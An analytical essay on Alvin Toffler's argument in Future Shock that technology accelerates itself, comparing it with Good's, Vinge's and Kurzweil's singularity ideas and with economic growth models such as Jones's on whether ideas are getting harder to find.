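# Alvin Toffler on technological change that speeds itself up

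## Toffler's argument that technology feeds on itself

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American writer on social and technological change who worked closely with his wife, Heidi Toffler (1929–2019). In "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article in the magazine *Horizon*, he coined the term future shock for the distress and disorientation people feel when they face too much change in too short a time. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) recounts that he compared this condition to the culture shock of travellers in foreign countries. The book *Future Shock* followed in July 1970, and Random House had printed it fifteen times by the next April. It came out under his name alone, but in it he calls Heidi "an active intellectual partner" and describes the book as "her book as well as mine". The belief that history is speeding up is older than the Tofflers' work; the historian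 Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904.

Most of *Future Shock* is about what rapid change does to people. Toffler explains why change speeds up in only part of chapter 2, but the rest of the book depends on that explanation. He calls the rising speed of change the "accelerative thrust" and treats it as a social force separate from the direction of change. He tells readers to take "will" to mean "probably", and where he lacks hard data he relies on anecdotes and the opinions of well-informed people. Chapter 2 freely mixes data, anecdotes, opinions and predictions, which do not deserve equal weight.

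### The innovation cycle

Toffler's definition of technology includes not only machines but also techniques, such as ways to breed fish, plant forests, count votes or teach history. He does not treat technology as the only cause of social change, since a shift in climate or fertility can also upset a society. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a futurist's rereading, notes that he calls technology "a" major force behind the acceleration, not "the" major force. He distinguishes it from the other causes because it "feeds on itself".

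Toffler describes innovation as a cycle with three stages. Someone has a creative and feasible idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the technology then spreads through society, a stage called diffusion. Diffusion helps people produce new ideas, which start the cycle again. As APF Compass notes, this is positive feedback, the systems theory term for a process whose output increases its own input.

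Toffler describes several ways in which the spread of a machine produces new ideas. Engineers can combine a new machine with all the existing ones. They must alter the machines to make them fit together, and these alterations are further innovations. People also use machines as models for thinking about other things. The clock came before the Newtonian picture of the universe as clockwork, and in the 1960s the computer was leading researchers in fields from political science to family psychology to think of people as parts of larger systems. In a note at the back of the book, Toffler adds a commercial route. When a company rents out its machines, as IBM did with computers and Xerox with copiers, customers can return thousands of them as soon as a better model appears, so the company has to spend heavily on research to stay ahead.

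Toffler also claims that the stages of this loop have grown shorter, so the loop speeds up instead of running at an even pace. He opens with long delays from the past: 2,000 years between Apollonius of Perga's discovery of conic sections and their use in engineering, a century and a half between the first English patent for a typewriter and typewriters that people could buy, and a century between Nicolas Appert's discovery of canning and an important canning industry. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because very long delays can turn up only among old discoveries. Nobody writing in 1970 could have observed a two-century delay for a discovery from 1950.

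Toffler has better evidence for the step from idea to application. Frank Lynn had studied twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics, integrated circuits and synthetic leather, and found that the average time from a major scientific discovery to a useful technology had fallen by more than 60 percent since the beginning of the century. Lynn did this work for a US national commission chaired by Howard Bowen. According to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the average fell from 37 years in 1885–1919 to 24 years in 1920–1944 and 14 years in 1945–1964, a total drop of 62 percent.

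Lynn divided the 37 years into 30 years of incubation, before anyone committed money to developing a product, and 7 years of commercial development. By the postwar period, incubation had dropped to 9 years and development to 5. So 21 of the 23 years saved came before development began, mainly because companies became much quicker at seeing that a discovery was worth developing. The sample was small and mixed, though. Consumer innovations took 20 years on average, compared with 34 for industrial ones, and those with federal money took 19, compared with 31 for private industry. If the later cases included more consumer goods or more federal projects, some of the fall reflects a different mix of cases. The commission warned that no small number of case studies could be conclusive.

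Toffler relies on Robert B. Young of the Stanford Research Institute for the step from application to diffusion. Young measured the time between an electrical appliance's first sale and the year its makers reached peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, including the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and 8 years for a group from 1939–1959, including television and the electric frying pan. Part of this contrast comes from the dates. An appliance first sold in 1939 had been around for only 31 years by 1970, so nothing in the later group could have matched the earlier average. Eight years is still far below 31, so some of the fall is probably real.

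It is doubtful that the same held outside the kitchen. According to *Technology and the American Economy*, Lynn found that diffusion sped up considerably between the early twentieth century and the interwar years but only slightly after 1945. The economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied twelve innovations in four industries for the same commission, found a slight and unclear tendency toward faster spread. Later findings on consumer goods are also mixed, though *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 consumer durables, found that diffusion sped up by roughly 2 percent a year from 1946 to 1980.

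The studies also don't measure how long diffusion takes to lead to new ideas, the step that makes the process a cycle. Lynn timed the step from discovery to use, and Young timed the step from first sale to peak production, so better samples of either would not fill this gap. Toffler supports the step back to new ideas with the examples of the clock and the computer and an argument about combinations.

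### The argument from combinations

Toffler argues that each new machine or technique changes all the existing ones, because people can combine them in new ways. He adds that as the number of techniques rises arithmetically, the number of possible combinations rises exponentially. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a combination.

A society with *n* techniques can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each technique can join with every other and dividing by two avoids counting a pair twice. It can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more techniques. Each technique is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ selections, and the subtraction removes those that contain only one technique or none.

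| Techniques | Pairs | Combinations of two or three | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 165 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,330 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,495 | 1,073,741,793 |

Only the last column grows exponentially, roughly doubling with every technique added. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of techniques, so its percentage growth slows down. The eleventh technique adds 10 pairs to 45, a gain of 22 percent, while the twenty-first adds 20 to 190, a gain of about 11 percent. If useful inventions mostly join two or three things, then new techniques arriving at a steady rate add more possibilities each year than the year before, but the growth is not exponential.

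Toffler's own example goes beyond pairs. The space programme joined the computer with sensing devices, communications equipment and power sources into what he calls a single super-machine. But that is only four components, far fewer than in most of the combinations counted in the last column. With twenty techniques, combinations of ten are the most common, and there are 184,756 of them. Hardly any would do anything. The count shows that a growing stock of techniques gives inventors more to try, which is a real reason to expect feedback, but it doesn't show how quickly they will find the few combinations that work.

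### Knowledge as fuel

Toffler compares technology to an engine and knowledge to its fuel, and says the engine gets "a richer and richer fuel every day". He measures the growth of knowledge mainly by counting publications. Before 1500, on the most optimistic estimates, Europe produced about 1,000 book titles a year. By 1950 it produced 120,000 a year, and by 1960 it took only seven and a half months to produce as many titles as it once had in a century, a rate of about 160,000 a year. The number of scientific journals and articles was doubling about every fifteen years. Toffler concedes that not every book advances knowledge, and checks the trend against the discovery of chemical elements. People knew eleven elements before Gutenberg printed with movable type in the fifteenth century. Chemists found some seventy more in the next 450 years, and after 1900 they isolated a new one about every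 three years.

In Toffler's account, the great leaps in knowledge followed new technologies: writing, movable type and, around 1950, the computer, which let researchers analyse and circulate data faster than ever before. His metaphor of technology as an engine and knowledge as its fuel rather obscures the point that this engine helps make its own fuel. Technology and learning therefore speed each other up, which adds a second loop to the innovation cycle. Toffler
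 changes Bacon's "knowledge is power" to "Knowledge is change".

### Three meanings of acceleration

Toffler admits early in chapter 2 that there is "no absolute way to measure change". Change is always relative to something that changes at a different speed. A rate of change is the number of events in a fixed period, so anyone measuring it must first decide what counts as an event, and social events are harder to define and count than physical ones. Toffler does not solve these problems. He appeals to widespread agreement among historians, scientists and economists that many social processes are speeding up, then presents many figures, each based on a different kind of event.

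Those figures show different things, because Toffler uses "acceleration" in three senses without separating them. If a library buys 100 books one year, 110 the next and 120 the year after, its yearly additions are getting larger. If its collection grows by 5 percent every year, the growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. If the growth rate itself rises, from 5 percent to 6 and then 7, the growth is super-exponential and the doubling time shrinks. All three curves bend upward on a graph, so they are easy to confuse by eye.

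His figures are just detailed enough to sort them out.

| What Toffler counts | Growth that his figures imply | Sense of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical elements | One every 6.4 years from about 1450 to 1900, then one every 3 years; in percentage terms, about 0.43 a year, then 0.35 | Larger yearly additions only |
| Journals and articles | 4.7% a year | Constant percentage rate |
| Output of the rich countries, 1960–1968 | 4.5–5.0% a year | Constant percentage rate |
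| Cities of a million people or more | 3.2% a year in 1850–1900, 3.4% in 1900–1960 | Nearly constant percentage rate |
| European book titles per year | 1.1% a year in 1500–1950, 2.9% in 1950–1960 | Rising percentage rate |
| French industrial production | 0.2% a year in 1910–1939, 7.1% in 1948–1965 | Rising percentage rate |
| Top speed of human travel | 2.4% a year in 1880–1938, 3.5% in 1938–1958 | Rising percentage rate |

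Chemists discovered elements about twice as often after 1900 as before, but so many were already known by then that the total grew by a smaller percentage each year.

Toffler's most dramatic evidence is for a rising percentage rate, but it is also his weakest. The book figures rest on a single decade. The French comparison is between a period that included a world war and the Depression and a seventeen-year period that began with postwar recovery. The speed series compares the average pace of a camel caravan with the top speed of a locomotive, and its last entries are speeds that only a few pilots and astronauts could reach. Toffler also says that economic output is doubling in less and less time, but his growth figures for the rich countries as a group cover only 1960–1968, so they cannot show this trend.

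Toffler could have used a steadier test, output per hour of work. *Technology and the American Economy* used it as an indirect measure of technical progress, having found no direct one. In the US private economy, it rose by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding agriculture, the rate rose from 2 to 2.5 percent. These increases in the percentage rate are modest, and the earlier period includes the Depression. The commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased in recent decades without a sharp break, whereas Toffler saw "a sudden bursting of the limits" in the same years.

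Some of the book's most quotable facts would hold even if the rate of growth never rose. Toffler repeats the common observation that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the number of people entering science doubles every fifteen years, and each lives for fifty years after entering, then 90 percent of all scientists are alive at any date. The economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that, by many statistical measures, the midpoint of human history falls within living memory also requires only steady exponential growth, under which half of everything ever produced always dates from the latest doubling period.

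If new techniques arise in proportion to the existing stock, the stock grows at a constant percentage rate. For that rate to climb, the innovation cycle must also get shorter, which is why Lynn's and Young's studies matter so much to Toffler's argument. If each cycle doubled the number of techniques, for example, a 37-year cycle would give growth of 1.9 percent a year, and a 14-year cycle would give 5.1 percent. But Lynn's figures of 37 and 14 years cover only one part of the cycle, and nobody had timed the whole of it.

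### Governing the pace

Slaughter (2001), writing as a historian of futures thinking, places *Future Shock* in a period when many people had stopped seeing the future as natural and begun to see it as a consequence of what they did or failed to do. Toffler applies that view in the last part of the book. In chapter 19 he argues that no amount of individual coping will help while society stays on "a runaway treadmill", so people must bring the accelerative thrust itself under control. He opposes stopping technology. He writes that turning back the clock would condemn billions to permanent misery, and that the world needs "not less but more technology", chosen with more care.

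Toffler wants four questions asked about every major innovation before its release. The first three concern its effects on the physical environment, on social and cultural life over the long run, and on people's values. The fourth, "What are its accelerative implications?", draws directly on chapter 2. Some innovations help people control the rate and direction of later advances, while others speed up many processes that no one controls. He thinks the problem has grown beyond any single invention, such as the supersonic transport or the breeder reactor, to whole chains of linked innovations.

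Toffler proposed that several institutions screen new technologies. Companies would keep staff to study the consequences of their own products, and might have to try a technology in a pilot area and report publicly on its effects before spreading it further. A technology ombudsman would investigate complaints and could sue. Panels of behavioural scientists would estimate the social impact of an innovation at different dates, and a public agency could seek an injunction to delay one that threatened "unrestrained accelerative pressures". Society might eventually gain some control over the pace of change by weighing technologies together, along with the time between them and how fast each would spread. Toffler preferred self-policing where it worked, and as little central control as possible.

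Toffler insists that none of this need limit the freedom to do research: "What is at issue is not discovery but diffusion, not invention but application." In his model, diffusion is a natural place to intervene because the spread of technology helps people produce new ideas, which completes the cycle. But if that is so, slower diffusion also means fewer new ideas, however free the laboratories remain, so his reassurance is hard to accept in full. He does not discuss this consequence in chapter 19, or ask how a panel could trace what an innovation will accelerate when the possible combinations are as numerous as he says in chapter 2. He grants that no one can ever know all the effects of an action, and puts his hope in trials with volunteers and in mathematical modelling.

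In his next major book, *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) writes that he concentrates less on acceleration "as such" and more on where change is carrying people. *Future Shock* had stressed the costs of change, and Toffler now gave equal importance to the costs of not changing certain things fast enough. He still assumed that change was accelerating. The agricultural revolution had taken thousands of years and the industrial one about three hundred, and he expected the third wave to finish within a few decades. Control was again the theme of *Powershift* (1990), which deals with "the control of changes still to come" (preface, quoted in Spinuzzi, 2010).

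In strategy+business' interview *Alvin Toffler* (2006), Toffler said that he might tone down some of the language of *Future Shock* but that its basic argument stood. He said timing had been the hardest thing to forecast. In the book, he had expected human cloning by 1985, relying on a Nobel Prize-winning biologist. He also restated his argument about combinations, this time applying it to knowledge, which "mates with other knowledge", so a larger stock of it allows more, and more varied, useful combinations. This improves on his 1970 version, which counted possible combinations rather than useful ones.

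By then Toffler called outdated knowledge "obsoledge", and he thought that companies, governments and individuals based many of their daily decisions on it. He did not fully acknowledge how much this changes his argument that knowledge fuels technology. If all knowledge eventually goes out of date, and faster change makes this happen sooner, then acceleration destroys usable knowledge as well as adding to it, and further technological change depends on the difference. Toffler told strategy+business that the quantity of stored data was an inadequate measure of knowledge, both because knowledge goes out of date and because quantity does not measure content. The same objections apply to his 1970 counts of titles, articles and pages.

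## How Kurzweil and the singularity writers changed the argument

In Toffler's innovation cycle, machines help people to have new ideas, but people still do the inventing. The statistician I. J. Good had already described a loop that does not need human inventors. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once someone designs a good enough machine, people can put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over "all the problems of science and technology".

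### Machines that design machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turned this remark into an argument five years before *Future Shock* came out. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the key passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

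Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. He gave a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but he didn't show how much better it would be or how long the design would take. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes a year to build, capability grows exponentially. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. But machines could also keep designing better machines without an explosion. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, the third by 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines improve forever but never become even 22 percent better than the first.

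Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, called runaway technological change the singularity. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s when speaking of the "ever accelerating progress of technology", but Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to the condition Toffler had described in 1970.

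Vinge expected progress to speed up because more intelligent minds would solve problems faster. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and they could create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

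Vinge also described how this could fail. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep it rising. The result would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress". Vinge's feedback therefore requires machines to take over the designing before the work becomes too complex for people, a condition that Toffler never set. By the time of his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge was presenting the singularity as one of several scenarios. In that scenario, exponential hardware growth has to last only long enough to produce "our post-human successors".

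### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil traces the acceleration back to the first living cells, so his account doesn't need a superhuman machine to start it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so the stages get shorter. DNA provided a record of evolution's experiments, and engineers use computers to design better computers. By his account, the first cells took billions of years, major changes in the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. A major technical shift took a century or two by AD 1000, and a few years by 2001.

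Toffler had used a shorter series of the same kind, taken from the biologist Julian Huxley. The time people needed for a comparable improvement in that series fell from 50,000 years in the early Palaeolithic to about a century after the rise of settled civilisation. Kurzweil's short history of the singularity idea goes from von Neumann to Good to Vinge and does not mention Toffler.

Kurzweil adds a second loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He also answers the objection that growth of this kind always runs out, as when rabbits reach a new habitat and multiply until they exhaust the food. He accepts this for any single approach to a problem, which he calls a paradigm and which follows an S-curve. But a new paradigm then takes over and starts another S-curve, and the sequence as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

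Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years in 1910–1950, every two years in 1950–1966 and every year by 2001. In *celebrating*, a reissue of three essays, Kurzweil (2020) explains why the next paradigm tends to be ready in time. As a paradigm matures, investors put research money into alternatives. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, around 1960, transistors already had a market in portable radios.

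This is a plausible account of computing, but it does not establish a law. Kurzweil applies it to "all of technology", yet he cites only four replacements, all from one unusually successful field. Investors who fund a search for alternatives can't guarantee that one exists.

### What makes growth faster than exponential

Kurzweil puts the two loops into equations in a supplement to the 2001 essay. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the *C*s are constants:

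*V* = *C*₁*W*

*W* = *C*₂ ∫ *V* d*t*

In Kurzweil's model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, *W*, and the rate at which people add knowledge is proportional to computing power. Combining these relationships gives d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Any initial knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate, so this loop by itself produces exponential growth. He calls the result a "regular Moore's Law", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

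To get something faster he brings in *N*, spending on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing in use:

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂*NW*

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now *C*₁*C*₂*N*, so it rises in proportion to spending. If it starts at 10 percent a year and spending doubles every decade, it reaches 20 percent after ten years and 40 percent after twenty, and the doubling time drops from about seven years to less than two. The growth is super-exponential because the model assumes that spending keeps rising. If spending levelled off, knowledge would grow exponentially. Kurzweil describes spending in his prose as part of the feedback, because better computers attract more money, but in his equations it rises with time whatever happens to computers.

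The equations also assume that doubling the computing power in use doubles the rate of discovery, no matter how much people already know. If discoveries get harder to make, the same feedback produces slower growth.

Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to a power proportional to *t*², which means that the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. He calls this a double exponential, but by his own definition the growth rate of a double exponential must itself grow exponentially. His equations do have such a solution. If spending starts at one unit and grows at rate *g*, and *W*₀ is the initial stock of knowledge, then

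*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*C*₁*C*₂/*g*)(eᵍᵗ − 1)]

The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the curve he fits to the historical data is a true double exponential. It implies doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. From it he predicts that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and all human brains together around 2049. He grants that raw computing capacity is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

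### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in 2000. He gets this figure by assuming that the rate doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade.

| Rate applied to each decade | Years of progress, 2000–2100 | Calendar years needed for a century of progress |
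|---|---|---|
| Rate at its start | 10,230 | 34 |
| Continuously rising rate | 14,759 | 30 |
| Rate at its end | 20,460 | 25 |

The last row is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024). Kurzweil seems to have counted this way, because he also writes that a century of progress will take only 25 years, and only the last row gives that figure. It has 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. A rate that doubles every decade grows by only 7.2 percent a year, so the claim requires only plain exponential growth, not the second loop.

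What a "year of progress" measures is much less clear. Kurzweil equates the overall rate of technical progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, but his examples range from the wheel to the World Wide Web, and he gives no rule for deciding what counts as a paradigm shift. Toffler had at least admitted that anyone measuring change must first define an event.

Estimates of progress in the twenty-first century can vary enormously with the unit used to measure it. Kurzweil's own curve for computing implies about 163 doublings of computing power per dollar over the century, which would take 196 years at the pace of 2000. If progress is instead measured in calculations per second per dollar, the same curve gives about 10⁴⁹ years of progress. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years lies between these two only because he assumed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and his support for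 that is a list of milestones he chose himself.

### The break with Toffler

Toffler had much of the material for Good's argument but made different use of it. In chapter 9 of *Future Shock* he describes machines that learn from their mistakes, and concludes that intelligence and creativity "are not a human monopoly". He enjoys telling how Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess and then lost to one. He also discusses linking human brains directly to computers, which the median respondent in a RAND Corporation study expected by 2020. This idea comes close to Kurzweil's singularity, in which people merge with their machines.

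Yet Toffler treats intelligent machines as either another novelty people will have to cope with or a means of coping. In chapter 19 he describes OLIVER, a proposed personal computer that would make minor decisions for an overloaded owner. He does not attribute acceleration mainly to machines that can invent.

In Toffler's cycle, each technology has to spread through society before it leads to the next. A machine of the kind Good imagined could design its successor before anyone outside the laboratory had used it, and Vinge thought the decisive changes might come within a month or two, or even a day or two. Kurzweil's model falls somewhere in between. Computers have to spread, because a computer that nobody buys adds nothing to *N*, but the equations count purchases and leave out how well people adjust. Kurzweil thinks people get used to each new pace so readily that they fail to notice the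 acceleration, whereas Toffler feared that the pace would overwhelm them.

They also disagree about where acceleration ends. Toffler quotes the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, who expected change to speed up to the "as-yet-unreached limits of human and institutional adaptability". That limit matters less if machines do the inventing. Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer work. Kurzweil's is a stretch of nearly vertical growth that stays finite at every date. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to become an issue only within a couple of centuries. He agrees that people could not keep up as they are, so he expects them to merge with machines.

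Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026) reports that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive in 2029. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by a date of about 2029 and expected human intelligence to grow as much as a millionfold by 2045.

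Toffler wanted society to screen new technologies and slow some of them down. Vinge thought this was hopeless for superhuman intelligence. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that bans it ensures someone else gets it first. He thought people could only hope to influence the conditions under which the runaway began. Kurzweil opposes giving up dangerous technologies and calls the wish to stop progress "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be".

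Toffler also faces a practical difficulty that neither Vinge nor Kurzweil raises. If machines improve one another inside a laboratory, the acceleration happens in research, which Toffler promised to leave free. A panel that screens products before release would see it too late.

Even people who welcome acceleration may want to control research itself. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", believes humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Yet Altman wants limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and considers them more important than requiring companies to release new models to the public before using them for automated research.

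## Whether feedback is enough to keep change accelerating

Kurzweil's equations assume that discoveries never get harder to make, and Toffler assumed much the same without stating it. If discoveries do get harder, technology can feed on itself for centuries while progress holds steady or slows. In a savings account that pays a fixed 2 percent, interest earns further interest, but every doubling of the balance takes about 35 years. If the bank cuts the rate as the balance rises, interest still earns interest, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

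### The sceptics' case

Andrew Curry, a futurist at the School of International Futures in London, objects in *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020) that growth tends to follow an S-curve, because reinforcing loops speed a system up and balancing loops hold it back. Curry thinks Toffler mistook the steep part of the curve for a new normal, and that he switched between two curves of very different lengths: the long expansion of the modern era and the short boom after the Second World War. Curry accepts that social and economic change sped up from the eighteenth century onwards. But by 2020 economic growth had been slowing for more than fifty years and population growth for almost thirty.

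Curry also calls Toffler's appeal to expert agreement circular. This is a fair criticism of the quotations in chapter 2, but less so of the figures on cities, energy and output that follow, which anyone can check against later events.

Another futurist, Adam Gordon, in *The Case against Future Shock*, denies that change is faster today than in earlier eras. He argues that a refrigerator that warns its owner about spoiled food matters far less than the first refrigerators, which reorganised kitchens and shopping and destroyed the ice trade. He says the same of microsurgery compared with anaesthesia, and of the mobile phone compared with the telegraph. He thinks people a hundred years ago probably suffered more future shock than people do now, if anyone could measure it. But his pairs favour the past, since most of them compare an original invention with a later refinement. They also compare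 how much each change mattered, whereas acceleration is about how quickly changes arrive. The telegraph may have mattered more than the mobile phone but taken longer to reach most people.

Toffler had already answered a similar objection in 2006, when strategy+business asked him whether the steam engine, the railway and the electric light had changed society even more fundamentally. He agreed that they had, but said that the Industrial Revolution took 300 years and happened only in England, then Europe, the United States and a few other places, while today's change was larger, increasingly global and much faster. But size and reach are different from speed, and his comparison of speeds is unreliable because he measured a finished revolution against one that he dated from the 1950s, which was only fifty years old and still going.

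### How strong the feedback has to be

The economist Charles Jones, in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out a model that turns this quarrel into a question about one number:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, *L* is research effort (usually the number of researchers), and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers increases the rate of discovery. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries; if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures the feedback from existing knowledge. When φ is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers discover more. When it is negative, earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones.

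Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(φ − 1)

With constant research effort, each doubling of knowledge multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ − 1). The table shows the results if knowledge initially grows at 2 percent a year.

| φ | Growth rate after knowledge doubles, relative to the old rate | Growth rate after 50 years | Growth rate after 90 years | Knowledge after 90 years, starting from 1 |
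|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 141% | 4% | 20% | 100 |

Existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge in every row, but the percentage growth rate rises only in the last. In the first row, researchers make more discoveries each year than the year before, but the growth rate still falls because the stock of knowledge grows by a larger percentage than the yearly additions do. In the last row, knowledge becomes infinite after 100 years, so something the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

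In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) finds the same threshold. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher exponent gives infinity at a finite date. He also describes a milder case, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*. Growth is then double exponential, like the curve Kurzweil fitted to computing, and stays finite at every date.

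Toffler's examples of clocks, computers and space programmes suggest that φ is above zero, but feedback alone produces acceleration only if φ is above 1. Jones sees little intuition or evidence even for a φ of exactly 1, which the economist Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 model. If φ were 1, growth would also speed up whenever research effort rose, yet American research effort has risen enormously without growth speeding up.

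Change sped up so much over the past few thousand years because research effort was growing too. Jones describes a small early population that needs 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea lets the land feed more people, and the larger population finds the next idea in, say, 800 years. If the population can double with every doubling of knowledge, and λ is 1, then even a φ of 0.5 raises the growth rate by 41 percent with each doubling, just as a φ of 1.5 would with a constant population.

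This second loop fits the long record, including the Huxley series that Toffler quotes, better than the idea that machines suggest new machines does. It also shows how acceleration can stop even if Toffler's innovation cycle keeps working. Once people grew rich enough, they had fewer children, and more technology no longer meant proportionally more people.

The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes a more hopeful view of the same history. It argues that although ideas get harder to find, people's ability to find them usually improves faster, so the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, which cites Toffler, Heylighen gives a reason this ability might keep improving: more efficient technology frees time and money for research and makes ideas cheaper to develop and test. By his estimate, long-distance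 communication became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years.

But research effort cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Jones attributes about 80 percent of post-war American growth per person to rising education and to a rising share of workers doing research in the advanced countries. Both have limits, though the research share is still small enough to rise for a long time. If φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge growth eventually settles at 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero.

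### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure research productivity in particular industries, products and firms, and in the whole economy. They divided the growth rate of a useful quantity, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers trying to raise it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

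The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. American crop yields grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. Across the whole American economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

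These figures give rough values for φ. If growth is steady and λ is 1, 1 − φ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of what researchers are improving. That makes φ about 0.8 for chips and between −2 and −4 for crops. Kurzweil drew his best evidence from computing, which is far closer to the threshold than farming, but even there the feedback was too weak to sustain growth without a growing number of engineers.

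The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from output, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a laboratory that keeps producing better seeds, which farmers are too cautious to plant. Yields would stagnate, and the researchers would look unproductive.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. It links US patents to Census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and so did breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.6 percent more patents; by the mid-2010s it got 4.8 percent more. The link between a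 firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents could not account for declined. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are not causal and that patents capture only some ideas.

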